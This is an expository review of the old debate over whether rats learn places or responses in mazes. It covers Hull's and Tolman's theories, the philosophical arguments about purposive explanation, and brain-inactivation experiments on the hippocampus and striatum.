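But nobody can count a rat's cues in advance, and if the experimenter works out r and i from how fast the rats learn, the formula will fit almost any pair of results. The theory can still be tested because it predicts a third result from the first two. If the total number of cues is the same in all three tasks, the rates for place alone and turn alone must add up to the rate for both together, as 0.6 and 0.2 add up to 0.8. Restle checked this prediction against three sets of maze data, including those of Galanter and Shaw and of Scharlock. Trabasso pointed out that Restle made these checks after the fact, using experiments not designed to test the prediction.

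Trabasso ran his own test on eighty human volunteers, in five groups of sixteen. They saw patterns of letters and had to find out which letters predicted the correct answer. Those who could use either of two letters learned fastest, and their learning rate was roughly the sum of the rates in the single-letter groups. By one method of calculation, the sum was 0.075 and the observed rate was 0.070. But a second method put the observed rate at 0.100, which suggests either that the learning curves did not have the shape the theory required or that the methods of estimation were biased. Trabasso suspected the methods were biased. His result supports the general idea that cues add up, but the groups were so small that only a sizeable error in the predictions would have been detectable.

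The theory explains the effect of the room's richness much better than the effect of the amount of training. In the dual-solution task both sets of cues are relevant, so under the equation the rat connects them with the correct choice at the same rate. In a probe trial from the opposite arm, the six place units then favour the west arm and the two turn units favour the east arm. The chance of going west climbs towards 6/8, or 0.75, and stays there however long the training lasts. The formula does not predict that place learners will become response learners, as the rats of Ritchie's group and of Hicks did. A defender could suppose that a run feels more uniform after much practice and that the number of turn cues therefore grows, but the theory does not include this assumption.

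### Place or compass direction

A rat that reliably goes to the west arm in the place task may not have learned where the food is. The food is in a fixed location, but it is also always west of the junction, whether the rat starts from the north or the south. The rat could use the window and the radiator to tell which way is west without representing any location. *The impact of fornix lesions in rats on spatial learning tasks* acknowledges this ambiguity by calling the task "place/direction" learning. The standard probe trial has the same ambiguity.

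Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews raised the objection in 1949 and tested it by moving the whole maze within the room. In a T-maze whose stem points north, with food at the end of the right-hand arm, a rat must turn right and go east to reach the food. If the experimenter slides the maze east until the end of its left-hand arm is where the food was, the rat must turn left and go west to reach the same spot in the room. Going to that place is the only strategy that works in both positions. By combining slides with rotations, the researchers also trained groups for which only the turn, or only the compass direction, consistently led to food.

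Hamilton, Akers and colleagues (2008) summarise the result in *The Relative Influence of Place and Direction in the Morris Water Task*: the groups that could rely on a single turn or a single direction made the fewest errors, and the group that could rely only on place made the most. Blodgett's group concluded that Tolman's place learners could well have been learning a direction. Skinner and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2003 with a criterion of eighteen correct trials out of twenty, which most of their place-trained rats never reached.

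Skinner's group suspected that the rats had failed because of how the maze was moved. Sliding it sideways changes the view from the start only slightly, so the rats may not have noticed that they were starting from somewhere new. Rotating the maze between trials made the two starting points easier to tell apart, and rats then learned the place problem as quickly as the turn and direction problems. Whyte found the same contrast in a T-maze filled with water. Rats can therefore learn to reach a fixed location even when its direction changes with the starting point, as long as they can tell where they are starting from. But with only two starting points, they could also solve the problem by learning to turn right when the room looks one way and left when it looks the other.

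Whyte also moved the maze for probe trials. She trained 33 rats to make one turn from one start arm to a hidden platform, then removed the platform and changed the maze in one of four ways.

| Change before the probe trial | What the rat's choice distinguishes |
|---|---|
| Maze shifted sideways | Old place, against old turn and old direction |
| Start from the opposite side | Old turn, against old place and old direction |
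| Both changes together | Old direction, against old place and old turn |
| Maze rotated by a quarter turn | Old place, against old turn, with no way to follow the old direction |

The second row is the usual cross-maze probe. It identifies rats that repeat a turn, but it cannot separate rats that return to a place from rats that head in the same direction. Across all four tests, Whyte's rats followed the turn or the direction more often than the place, after both 16 and 64 training trials. The early preference for place that other experimenters reported with this probe may therefore be partly a preference for direction.

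Hamilton's group found an especially clear preference for direction in the Morris water task. In this task, a rat swims in a round pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform just below the surface. They trained rats from four starting points with the platform always in the same part of the room. Then they removed the platform and moved the pool sideways by 75 centimetres, half its width. A rat could swim to where the platform had been in the room or to the corresponding spot in the shifted pool, which lay in the familiar direction from the start. In every test, after 60, 120, 180 and 240 training trials, all eight rats went first to the corresponding spot in the pool. Eight other rats, whose pool had not moved, all went first to the correct location in the room.

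The rats also searched at about the right distance from the pool wall, so they seem to have learned more than a compass bearing, using the room for direction and the pool for distance. In this task at least, a "place" was mainly a position within the apparatus. Rats did show a modest preference for the true location in the room when the experimenters filled the pool to the brim, so that the wall almost disappeared as a landmark.

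The ambiguity between place and direction weakens Tolman's case for a map more than it helps Hull's case for movements. A rat that goes west from both start arms has to turn opposite ways, so no single turn explains its behavior. But keeping to a direction is much simpler than knowing a layout. It would lead the rat to the west arm from any start in a fixed cross maze, but to the wrong spot if the maze were moved.

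### Place learning and acting for the food

In their review, Leising and Blaisdell, like many later writers, classify a place strategy as goal-directed and a response strategy as habitual. This classification is appealing because long training and stress make rats repeat a turn, and people also associate these conditions with acting automatically. If it were correct, every probe trial in the cross maze would test whether the rat was acting for the food.

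Experimenters change the start arm, the objects in the room or the position of the cross maze to find out which cues control the rat's choice. In all these experiments, the choice can't show whether the rat is acting for the food, because the rat is as hungry on the probe trial as it was in training and has no reason to value the food any less. Testing that requires outcome devaluation, which lowers the food's value to the rat before the probe trial.

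## Why stimulus-response theory has difficulty with places

If a rat has always started from the north arm of the cross maze and turned right to reach food in the west arm, it must turn left to get there from the south arm. In a well-furnished room, most rats do so on an early probe trial, although a left turn in that maze has never brought them food. Hull's theory has no obvious explanation for how reward could have strengthened a movement that the rat had not made. This difficulty remains whether or not the rat wants the food.

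### The argument from location

An S-R link needs a stimulus that acts on the rat's senses at the moment of choice, because nothing else can trigger the response. The theorist must also be able to specify the response as a movement, because reward is supposed to strengthen what the rat has just done. Suppose a rat running from the north reaches the junction with a window on its right and a radiator on its left, turns right, and finds food. After twenty such runs, that view of the window and radiator is strongly linked to a right turn.

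When the rat arrives from the south, the window is on its left and the radiator on its right. If this view is too different to trigger the link, the rat has no learned tendency to turn either way and should choose more or less at random. If the view is similar enough to trigger it, the rat should turn right, into the empty east arm. Greater hunger should then make this mistake more likely, because drive multiplies both potentials in Hull's equation and widens the gap between them. The rat should not prefer the left turn in either case.

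The argument applies only when the rat starts from a point it has not used before. In the place task, rats learn to reach the food from both ends, so an S-R theorist can suppose that they learn two links, one for the view from each end. Tolman's rats learned this task quickly, but that is less of a problem for Hull than a single left turn on a probe trial.

It is also unclear what the stimulus could be, because a location is not a sight or a sound. The end of the west arm may be the spot between the window and the door, about a metre from the wall, and several different combinations of landmarks would be enough to identify it. An animal that knew the layout could still find the spot with the window covered or the radiator gone, as long as enough other landmarks remained, whereas a response linked to the sight of the window would fail once the window was covered. But experimenters usually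 leave every object in place for the cross-maze probe, so the standard result does not show that rats can do without any particular landmark. Modern modellers can treat the learner's location as part of its current state, but Hull would have had to explain how the rat works out its location from what it sees.

### Generalisation from similar views

Animals give trained responses to stimuli that resemble the ones they were trained with, which psychologists call generalisation. Generalisation from the view at the start adds to the difficulty for Hull's theory, because the more the view from the south resembles the view from the north, the more often the rat should turn right, as trained, and miss the food.

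If a rat attaches a separate turn to each view, that explains why it has trouble learning a place when the experimenter slides the maze sideways, which hardly changes the view from the start. Later experiments that Whyte cites found that rats succeed in a variety of spatial tasks when the starting points are easy to distinguish, or when the rats face a different way at each, as an S-R theorist would also expect.

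Generalisation helps more to explain the probe trial if the relevant stimulus is the view along an arm. In training, the rat turned right, saw the west arm with the window beyond it, ran forward and found food, so the sight of the west arm became linked to running forward. On the probe trial, the rat comes from the south, stops at the junction and looks both ways. On its left it sees nearly the same view of the west arm as before, and it runs forward. The rat reaches the right place by responding to a stimulus with a movement, without needing a map.

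Rats do look back and forth at choice points. In Berkeley experiments where rats learned to tell visual patterns apart, they did this most as they began to learn and less once they had learned. If the same happens in the cross maze, it might help explain why rats go to the old place early in training and repeat the turn later. A practised rat that no longer stops to look would never see the west arm before turning. Rats in the sunburst maze also had ample time to look. Tolman and colleagues recorded an average of three and a half minutes before a rat committed to a path, and every rat first went round the edge of the table and tried more than one other path.

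This explanation requires that the rat face west before it commits to an arm, that the sight of the east arm not set off running just as well, and that the old right turn not happen first. An experimenter could test it by screening the arms so that the rat can see along one only after entering it. The explanation has more trouble with an animal that heads directly for a place it cannot see. Rats in the Morris water task swim fairly straight to a hidden platform from several points on the edge of the pool. Rats that have practised from all those points could have learned a separate heading for the view from each. But in 1981 Richard Morris, who devised the task, also trained rats from a single starting point and then released them from new ones, and they still swam fairly directly to the platform.

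### Approach as a response

Kenneth Spence, Hull's collaborator and a leading defender of S-R theory, treated approaching a cue as a response that reward can strengthen. On this view, the cross maze compares two habits, approaching the window and turning right. If the window is beyond the west arm, a rat that approaches it will turn right from the north and left from the south. A single stimulus-response link explains both turns, so the left turn on the probe trial is no longer a problem for S-R theory.

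It also explains a result that Tolman presented as evidence for broad maps. Benbow Ritchie, one of his co-authors, trained 50 rats on a raised T-maze, half with food at one end of the crossbar and half with food at the other. After 20 runs, he moved the starting path and table to the opposite side of the room, turned them around, and offered a fan of paths. Of the 42 rats that chose within seven minutes, most took paths leading straight towards the side of the room where their food had been, rather than paths pointing to the exact spot. Tolman concluded that the rats' maps were accurate about the side of the room but not about the position of the food. But the room had lamps in it, and a rat that had only learned to approach something on that side would have behaved in much the same way.

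The stimulus-response explanation depends on where the cues are. Suppose the only distinctive object is a radiator beyond the north arm. A rat from the north reaches the junction with the radiator behind it, and a rat from the south reaches it with the radiator straight ahead. The food is to the west, at right angles to the radiator, so neither approaching the radiator nor avoiding it will lead to the food. The rat could learn to turn until the radiator is on its right, which works from both starts. But this means turning right from the north and left from the south. The theorist can call both turns one response only by specifying which way the rat must face at the end.

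Adding more cues helps stimulus-response theory somewhat. A rat that has learned to approach three objects beyond the west arm can still get there after someone removes one of them. This explanation is harder to extend to a platform in open water with nothing beside it, because a rat that approached objects on the wall would swim past the platform. O'Keefe and Nadel, who developed Tolman's idea into a theory of the brain in 1978, called approaching a landmark "guidance" and classed it separately from navigation by a map. Whyte describes their scheme as grouping guidance with turn learning, although guidance can produce the same choice as a map in the cross maze.

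Spence's proposal is plausible for many experiments in which a conspicuous object stood near the food. However, "approach" includes anything that brings the rat nearer to the cue, such as turning left, turning right, running or wading. An S-R theorist can use approach to explain the probe trial only by giving up the requirement that the response be a particular movement.

### The habit-family hierarchy

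Hull worked on the problem of alternative routes more than a decade before Tolman's group published its cross-maze results. In *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning*, Hull (1934) assumed that a rat comes to any maze with many ways to get from one point to another, which it has acquired by running about in open space since it was young. He called a set of action sequences a habit family if they all begin with the same stimulus and end with the same reaction. For example, a walker who finds a pool of water across a footpath can go round it on the left or right, and either detour leads back to the path.

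The members of a family form a hierarchy because the animal prefers the shorter ones. Hull derived this preference from his principle that a reward strengthens actions close to it more than distant ones. In the second part of the paper, Hull estimated the effect for one path of 10 units and another of 38. Two runs along the short path would strengthen the tendency to take it by 0.856, while eight runs along the long path would strengthen the tendency to take the long path by only 0.768. A rat could therefore come to prefer the short path even after taking it much less often than the long one.

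Hull also assumed that once one member of the family has brought the animal to a goal in a new situation, the others become available there without practice. He illustrated this with an experiment on three dogs, two of them blind from the first days of life, that learned to open a food box by lifting a latch. The experimenter turned the box in stages until the door was at the south-east corner. The sighted dog took the direct route to it after seven trials, while the blind dogs were still going the long way round, past the door's earlier positions, after more than forty trials. Hull suggested that the blind dogs had been unable to build an effective family of routes without sight. But sight would also help a dog learn the layout, or simply let it see the door, so the difference doesn't favour his explanation over others.

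The theory gives more specific predictions for a maze in which the rat has learned to pass a closed door, run into a blind alley and come back to find the door open, with food behind it. Hull considered what happens when the door is open from the start. He supposed that practice strengthens the tendency to take the long route, and that repeatedly finding the door closed inhibits attempts to take the short one. A loud buzzer just before the choice would weaken the practised tendency and partly lift the inhibition. The strengths in the table are Hull's illustrative figures.

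| Training on the long route | Strength of long route | Strength of short route | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 5 | 8 | Short |
| Moderate | 6 | 7 | Short |
| Heavy | 7 | 4 | Long |
| Heavy, with a buzzer just before the choice | 5 | 6 | Short |

Hull chose these numbers after experimenters had published both kinds of result. Some rats had taken the short path when it became available, and others had kept to the long one for some time before changing. The prediction about the buzzer went beyond those results, so it was a real test of the theory. Tolman and colleagues thought these experiments mainly tested whether the rat noticed the open door. Two of the earlier experimenters had concluded that the choice depended on how fast the rat was running when it reached the door.

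The habit family can also explain observations that seem to call for a map. Tolman and colleagues mention that Lashley saw rats climb out of his maze and run directly towards the food box. If the family includes a direct run across open ground, the rat should take it when it can, because it is the shortest route. Hull similarly explained that rats tend to enter blind alleys that point towards the food because these alleys look like the start of a short route. He also deduced that these errors should increase for a while as the rat learns, before they decline.

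In the cross maze, however, Hull's two assumptions don't explain how runs from the north arm teach the rat which way to turn from the south arm. Even if the rat has many routes available and prefers short ones, it must be influenced by where the food is relative to its present position, because the shortest route from the south arm begins with a left turn if the food is in the west and a right turn if it is in the east. Years of running in open space can teach the rat how to turn left, but not that left is the way to this food from this arm. Hull expected the transfer between routes to follow from more general principles, and he sketched how the derivation might go.

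Hull proposed raising rats in a hammock with their legs on a small treadmill, so that they could exercise without getting anywhere. He expected these rats to show less transfer between routes. But Tolman could expect the same result, because the rats would never have had any space to learn about.

### Anticipatory goal responses

Hull suggested that the routes in a family are connected by parts of eating that the rat performs before it reaches the food. A rat can't chew and swallow while it runs, but it can salivate or make slight movements of the mouth. Hull argued that these responses occur earlier and earlier in the run until they appear at the start. He called them fractional anticipatory goal reactions (r_G). Each one produces a sensation (s_G), which can become linked to whatever the rat does next, just as a light or a tone can.

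This device lets an S-R theorist explain how food that is not yet present can influence a choice. The distant food has no effect on the rat, but the rat's own salivation does, because it is happening now. Hull had prepared the idea in 1930, in *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms*, by describing "pure stimulus acts", whose only function is to set off other acts. For example, most people can't say offhand how they button a coat with one hand, but they can report the final movement after letting the hand go through the motions. The early motions fasten nothing, but each one brings on the next. Hull noted that such acts can shrink. Cats that Thorndike released from a box only when they scratched themselves eventually gave just a quick wave of the paw.

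Eating produces the same sensations whether the food was on the left or the right, so a rat that salivates on reaching the junction from the south has no more reason to turn left than right. The explanation works if the rat looks along both arms and salivates more when it looks west. The stronger sensation then sets off running. This is the same account as generalisation from the view along an arm, with salivation as an extra step, and it too depends on the rat looking west before it chooses. The extra step connects the account with the food, since a rat could salivate for one food and not for another.

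The rat must also make these small responses before it turns, and they must differ enough between views to guide the turn. In 1934 Hull conceded that psychologists knew very little about them. Salivation was the best-studied case, and it varied with the situation. Beyond that, he thought it conceivable that a pattern of light alone might produce hidden reactions of the right kind. If a theorist can appeal to hidden reactions whenever a rat makes an unexpected choice, the theory will be hard to refute.

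In an experiment at Spence's own laboratory at Iowa, Spence and Lippitt put food in the left arm of a Y-maze and water in the right, and ran rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty to each side equally often. They then made some of the rats hungry and others thirsty. On the next run, the hungry rats more often went left and the thirsty rats more often went right. The sensations of hunger couldn't have become linked to a left turn during training, because the rats had not been hungry. To explain this result with the same idea, Hull's followers would have to say that merely coming across food had made a well-fed rat begin, slightly, to eat, and that hunger later revived this response at the junction.

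In a footnote to the 1930 paper, Hull considered whether a pure stimulus act might shrink until only a trace in the nervous system remained. He thought this conceivable but unlikely, and added that his hypothesis could accommodate it. If this happened, past food would have left the rat with an internal state that is aroused by the sight of the west arm and directs the rat towards it. That is very close to what Tolman meant by an expectation. Hull would still disagree with Tolman about how the state arises, but he could no longer say that learning consists only of links from stimuli to movements.

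### Defining a response by what it achieves

B. F. Skinner, the most influential behaviourist after Hull, avoided the search for the right movement by defining responses by their effects. He called a class of responses that have the same effect on the surroundings an operant. A rat that presses a lever with its left paw, its right paw or its nose has made the same response each time, because each movement closes the switch. Reward makes the whole class more frequent. Skinner argued that behaviour counted in this way shows orderly changes, and that a record of separate muscle contractions does not.

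If "going to the west arm" is an operant, the probe trial is easy to describe. Reward strengthened the response of going to the west arm, and the rat made that response again when it started from the south, this time by turning left. The description fits Macfarlane's swimming rats equally well.

The operant account fits the result so well partly because the theorist picks the class of behavior after seeing the result. On every training run from the north, the rat both went to the west arm and turned right, so reward followed both classes on the same occasions. The definition of an operant doesn't tell us which class was strengthened. If the rat turns right on the probe trial, the theorist can say that turning right was the operant. With a lever, the experimenter has usually rewarded many variants of the response. But no left turn from the south was ever rewarded in the maze, so the theorist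 needs a reason to include it in the strengthened class.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) that psychologists who describe responses this way concede the main point to purposive explanation. He called an explanation teleological if it accounts for an event by the fact that some goal requires it. S-R psychologists claimed to avoid such explanations by correlating stimuli with movements. Taylor replied that they actually correlated situations with actions, such as getting to the food box, and that an action includes whatever movements the situation requires. To predict which way the rat will turn from the south, the psychologist has to work out which turn would get it to the west arm, so the result is part of the law and not just a convenient label for the behaviour.

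The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who based his own theory of goals on Taylor's book, took from it the idea of an instrumental property. An animal has this property when it is in a position where a certain movement would produce a certain result. At the junction, a right turn would take a rat from the north to the west arm, and a left turn would take a rat from the south there. One generalisation covers both rats: each makes the turn that would take it to the west arm. A law about turns alone needs a separate clause for each rat and does not explain why the second holds.

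The generalisation still needs a qualification, because a trained rat will go west even if the experimenter has quietly moved the food to the east arm. We can predict its turn from where the food has been, or from where the rat takes it to be, so the purposive explanation has to include something the rat has learned. Taylor doesn't say in this argument what that is.

The best behaviourist answer is that psychologists can describe behaviour by its result without explaining it by its result. They can count all the movements that reach the west arm as one response, even though each movement is caused by what the rat sees and by the changes that earlier runs left in its brain. Food the rat reached in the past influences its movements, but the food it is about to reach does not. In 1930 Hull treated purpose as a stimulus, such as hunger cramps, that persists throughout a sequence of acts, and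 predicted that engineers might one day build a machine with the same freedom of action.

This answer refutes the view that purposive behaviour can't have a mechanical explanation. A machine that stored a map and computed its route would satisfy Taylor's teleological law and contain only ordinary causes. But the answer doesn't show that S-R theory is the mechanical explanation. Hull had promised to derive the left turn from links between stimuli and movements, and his derivation fails at that step unless the rat looks along the arms first. Taylor regarded the choice between the two kinds of explanation as empirical. He thought the work on how animals find their way favoured the purposive kind, but that the evidence as a whole was not yet enough for a definite answer.

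### Whether the question is a factual one

Howard Kendler, an S-R psychologist, argued in 1952 that the dispute had no factual content. He called the question "what is learned?" a theoretical blind alley and pointed out that habit strength and cognitive maps are both intervening variables. Their whole meaning, he thought, lies in how they connect training conditions with later behaviour. In his view, asking whether the rat has "really" learned a map or a habit treats a theorist's shorthand as if it were an object inside the rat. Two years earlier, Spence had similarly dismissed as irrelevant Tolman's comparison of the brain to a map room and of S-R theory to a telephone switchboard. He held that the concept of habit got its meaning from the mathematical function relating it to the experimental variables.

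Kendler's argument works when two theories make the same predictions everywhere. If a follower of Hull reduces the anticipatory goal response to a neural trace that does everything an expectation does, nothing the rat does will show which name is correct. But "turn right" and "go west" lead to different arms when the rat starts from the south. Kendler could reply that the probe trial only tests two functions relating training to behaviour, and that "a habit of turning right" is a name for one of them. That is a reasonable way to speak, but we still want to know which function holds for this rat, which is the original question.

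He also assumed that an intervening variable can only be shorthand. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) had already observed that Hull used "intervening variables" and "hypothetical entities" roughly interchangeably, and they argued for keeping the two apart. Unlike a variable that only summarises data, a hypothetical state of the animal either exists or doesn't, and evidence other than the behaviour that first suggested it may bear on whether it does.

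Tolman and colleagues had tried to give the question factual content in 1946 by defining an expectation through what the rat would do. Their definition has this logical form:

P → (Q ↔ R)

P describes the conditions of the sunburst test, with a hungry rat, a blocked path and a direct path to location L. Q is the statement that the rat runs down the direct path, and R is the statement that it expects food at L. When P is true, Q and R are either both true or both false. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had recommended this form for properties that appear only under certain conditions. Following him, Tolman's group defined what it is for a rat to expect food, but not the noun "expectation". They compared this with physics, in which an experimenter needs to know when a body has a charge but not what a charge is.

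They stated that a definition is a decision about words and can't be true or false. They concluded from their 19 successful rats that some rats did meet the definition, which is a factual question.

The definition has awkward consequences. Since R is true only when Q is, the 34 rats that ran down other paths did not expect food at L, even if they had some idea of where it was. A rat that took the direct path because it was heading for the lamp did expect food there. The definition also doesn't settle whether a rat expects food if it is not hungry or has not been tested. Tolman's group insisted that a person who believes there is bread in the kitchen still believes it when he has no appetite and does nothing, but their definition doesn't support the same conclusion about a rat.

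It also mentions only one kind of test. To apply "expects food at L" to the cross maze, Tolman would need another sentence of the same form, with a new starting arm in place of the blocked path. One such sentence only decides how to use the phrase, but the two together would imply that a rat that met both sets of conditions would either pass both tests or fail both, and that could be false.

The existing results suggest that many rats may learn enough to go west from an unfamiliar arm but not enough to pick out a short cut, although these results come from different animals in different rooms. When Gentry and his colleagues repeated the sunburst experiment, no more than one rat in twenty took the path towards the food, while in several cross-maze experiments most rats went to the old place on an early probe. Rats would produce this pattern if they kept to a compass direction or recognised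 the view along the west arm.

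## Experiments that switch off parts of the brain

A probe trial shows only which kind of learning controls the rat's behaviour, so a rat that repeats its practised turn may still remember where the food was. MacCorquodale and Meehl had accepted that evidence other than behaviour might bear on an animal's hidden states. Temporary inactivation combines such evidence with behavioural evidence. The experimenter briefly switches off one region of the brain and watches what the rat does. If the rat has also learned the maze in a way that does not depend on that region, it may now use that learning instead.

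Permanent damage, called a lesion, is harder to interpret than temporary inactivation. A rat with a lesion made before training learns the task with an altered brain and may solve it differently from an intact rat. If the experimenter instead inactivates the region just before the probe trial, the rat has learned normally, and inactivation can affect only how it uses what it learned.

### The two regions

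Neuroscientists already had reasons to connect the hippocampus, a curved structure beneath the cortex, with places. Some of its neurons, called place cells, fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. In 1978 O'Keefe and Conway recorded from place cells in rats on a curtained maze with four landmarks. Many of the cells kept firing in the same part of the maze after the experimenters removed two of the landmarks. This suggests that the brain works out a location from several cues together, but it does not show that the rat uses that location to choose an arm.

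The caudate nucleus is part of the striatum, a region deep in the forebrain that helps to select movements. In 1989 Packard, Hirsh and White compared damage to the caudate with damage to the fornix, a bundle of fibres connecting the hippocampus with other regions. *Place vs. Response Learning* describes the two tasks they used, both in a maze with eight arms. In one task, lights marked the four arms with food, and the rat could collect food from each lit arm twice. In the other, every arm held food once, without lights, and the rat had to remember which arms it had already visited. Rats with caudate damage did worse at the task with lights, while rats with fornix damage were worse at remembering which arms they had visited.

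### Packard and McGaugh's experiment

Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of hippocampus or caudate-nucleus with lidocaine*, applied this approach to the cross maze. They gave rats four trials a day for seven days, always from the same start box and with food in the same arm. On day 8, each rat had a probe trial from the opposite start box. It then had seven more days of training and another probe trial on day 16.

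Three minutes before each probe trial, the experimenters injected saline or lidocaine into both sides of the brain, in the upper part of the hippocampus for some rats and the upper outer part of the caudate for others. Lidocaine is a local anaesthetic that temporarily stops nerve cells from firing. The saline injections were a control for the effect of the injection itself. The table shows which choice was more common in each group.

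| Injection before the probe trial | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Saline | Place | Turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate | Place | Place |

With practice, the rats given saline switched from going to the same place to repeating the same turn, as intact rats had in earlier experiments. On day 8, rats with an inactive hippocampus had no preference, which suggests that they could not use what they knew about the place and had not yet learned the turn well enough to rely on it. By day 16 they repeated the turn, so doing so did not require a working hippocampus.

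On day 16, saline rats repeated their turn, but rats with the same training and an inactive caudate went to the arm where the food had been. If practice had erased the memory of the place, or made the rats unable to use it, then blocking the turn should have left them choosing at random, as the rats with an inactive hippocampus did on day 8. They could not have learned the food's location in the three minutes between the injection and the trial, so they must have kept the memory through the extra week of training. Packard, in *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*, describes the inactivation as having "unmasked" the place memory.

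However, the maze gives a rat only two arms to choose from, so anything that made it reverse its usual turn would look like a memory for the place. The place task, in which the start arm varies, helps to rule this out, because a rat that only reversed its turns would be right half the time. According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, damage to the outer striatum slows learning of the response task but not of the place task, so rats with that damage can still find a fixed arm from both ends. The memory that survived until day 16 may still have been of a compass direction rather than a location, since both lead to the same arm.

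Inactivating both regions also makes the results hard to explain by a general loss of sight, movement or motivation, because a rat needs all of these whichever way it has learned the maze. The effect of injecting the hippocampus could, on its own, mean that lidocaine makes rats less alert or less hungry and that place learning suffers first because it is harder. But the same drug in the caudate left place choices intact and abolished the preference for the turn. Neuroscientists call this pair of results a double dissociation.

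### Strengthening one kind of learning

Packard then tried to strengthen each kind of learning. In a 1999 experiment that he describes in the same article, he injected glutamate, a chemical that excites neurons, into one of the two regions after early training trials. Rats given saline again favoured the place on day 8 and the turn on day 16. On both days, rats given glutamate in the hippocampus mostly went to the place, while those given it in the caudate mostly repeated the turn.

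He gave the drug after the rat had run, so it could not have helped the rat see the room or make the turn on that trial. It more likely strengthened the memory of that trial. The result also shows that the turn can prevail after only 28 trials, and can fail to prevail even after 56. The usual change between days 8 and 16 seems to depend on the relative strength of the two kinds of learning, and an experimenter can make it happen earlier or later.

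The two can also interfere with each other during learning. *Place vs. Response Learning* cites several experiments in which rats learned the response task faster with the hippocampus damaged or inactive. Chang and Gold found that extra objects around the maze slow learning of that task. Both findings suggest that remembering places interferes with learning a turn.

The same review lists seven later studies of the dual-solution task that broadly agree with Packard and McGaugh, and one that does not. In sharks, goldfish and turtles, damage to areas that probably correspond to the mammalian hippocampus also impairs place learning but not response learning.

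A hidden memory can also be of a turn rather than a place. In 2012 Smith and colleagues used light to switch off the infralimbic cortex, a small region at the front of the brain, in rats that had learned to make turns in a T-maze. This disrupted the turning. After the rats had formed a new turning response, the experimenters switched the region off again, and the old response came back. The rats had kept the old response in memory, although their choices on ordinary trials no longer showed it.

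### The inner and outer striatum

Packard and McGaugh injected the outer, or lateral, part of the caudate. Damage to the inner, or medial, part has nearly the opposite effect. In *Contributions of striatal subregions to place and response learning*, Yin and Knowlton (2004) damaged either the lateral striatum or the front or rear of the medial striatum before training. They then trained the rats, with four trials a day, to start from the south and turn left for food in the west. After seven days and again after fourteen, they gave the rats a probe trial starting from the north. Most of the rats with damage to the rear medial part turned left on both probes, unlike the rats in the other groups. Yin and Knowlton concluded that this part helps rats navigate by place.

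Yin and Knowlton's experiment is weaker evidence than Packard and McGaugh's about what an intact rat does. Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018), in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze*, point out that Yin and Knowlton's rats did not mostly choose the place after 28 trials, so the lesion had no strong early preference to remove. Yin and Knowlton also damaged the medial striatum before training, so the rats may have learned the turn sooner than intact rats would, rather than lost the use of a place memory.

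Work with mice suggests that the medial striatum does more than support place choices. *Place vs. Response Learning* reports that medial damage makes rats slower to switch when the rewarded place moves to the opposite arm and when the rewarded turn changes from left to right. The rats seem to have trouble giving up an old solution of either kind. *Complementary Roles of the Hippocampus and the Dorsomedial Striatum* compared eight mice with medial damage to ten controls in a star-shaped water maze. Seven of the controls came to use the direct path to the goal, but none of the damaged mice did. Half of the damaged mice had no clear way of solving the maze, and only two relied on a fixed sequence of turns. As a group, the damaged mice swam as fast as the controls but did not improve over the sessions, whereas mice with an impaired hippocampus did. If the medial striatum served only place learning,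 damage to it should have left more of the mice able to learn the turns.

The position and size of a lesion can determine the result. Lee, André and Pittenger had earlier found that large lesions of the upper striatum can improve spatial learning in a water maze, presumably by removing competition. In *Lesions of the dorsomedial striatum delay spatial learning* (2014), they confined the damage to the medial part, and spatial learning was slower. They also note that no precise anatomical or chemical boundary separates the medial part from the lateral part. An injection that spreads a little too far could affect both, so "the caudate" in older studies may cover regions with opposing effects.

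### Rats that learned the turn first

Asem and Holland (2013), in *Immediate Response Strategy and Shift to Place Strategy in Submerged T-Maze*, found that the order in which rats come to rely on place and habit depends on the reward. Packard and McGaugh's results had encouraged the view that the hippocampus learns a place quickly and the striatum slowly builds up a habit that takes over. Asem and Holland put a four-arm maze in a tank surrounded by a black curtain with white shapes on it. Some rats swam from the south arm to a hidden platform in the east or west arm. Others ran through the same maze without water to find sugar pellets. All the rats had two training trials a day, and the probe trials started from the north arm.

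| Reward | Choices on the first probe | Choices on the last probe |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from water | 6 place, 16 turn | 21 place, 3 turn |
| Food | 12 place, 4 turn | 3 place, 13 turn |

The swimmers had their first probe after only four training trials and their last after about 40. The food group had its first after eight or sixteen trials and its last after about 80. Asem and Holland report that 18 of 24 swimmers repeated the turn in the early probe, but their figures for the separate groups, eight of ten and eight of twelve, add up to 16 of 22. If each swimmer had a 50% chance of repeating the turn, 16 or more of 22 would do so only about once in 38 experiments, so the early preference for turning probably wasn't chance.

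Asem and Holland suggest that being put in water stresses rats and provokes automatic movements, and that escape quickly reinforces whatever movement came before it. Experiments on the amygdala, a region involved in fear, lend this some support. Rats can learn both places and turns without the amygdala, but injecting anxiety-causing drugs there makes them favour the turn. Inactivating it also prevents a predator's smell from improving response learning. Stress explains the early turning better than the later change to the place. It would explain both only if the rats became calmer as escape grew familiar, or if the place took longer to learn in the water.

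The water version seems to depend on the same brain regions as the food version, so the reversed order does not mean that swimmers were using an unrelated system. The reversal undermines any rule that place learning comes first. It also suggests that not every repeated turn is a habit, because a habit that grows slowly with repetition should not control most rats after four trials and then give way to place learning over the next 36.

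### What the labels rest on

Packard's article assigns "cognitive" memory to the hippocampus and S-R or habit memory to the caudate, and concludes that the old debate may have gone wrong by trying to fit all learning into a single theory. The experiments support that conclusion well, because learning only a turn would not explain the rats' place choices on day 16, and learning only a map would not explain why blocking the caudate changed their choice.

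These experiments support the two labels less well. Caudate damage impaired rats on an eight-arm task in which they had to approach a light wherever it appeared, and reaching it could require a turn in either direction. The caudate therefore must do more than store left and right turns. That result fits Spence's view, since he counted approaching a cue as a response. He could also have said that both kinds of learning are S-R but depend on different parts of the brain. A rat would then reach the west arm on day 16 by approaching a familiar view, using a link that depends on the hippocampus, while the link to a turn would depend on the caudate.

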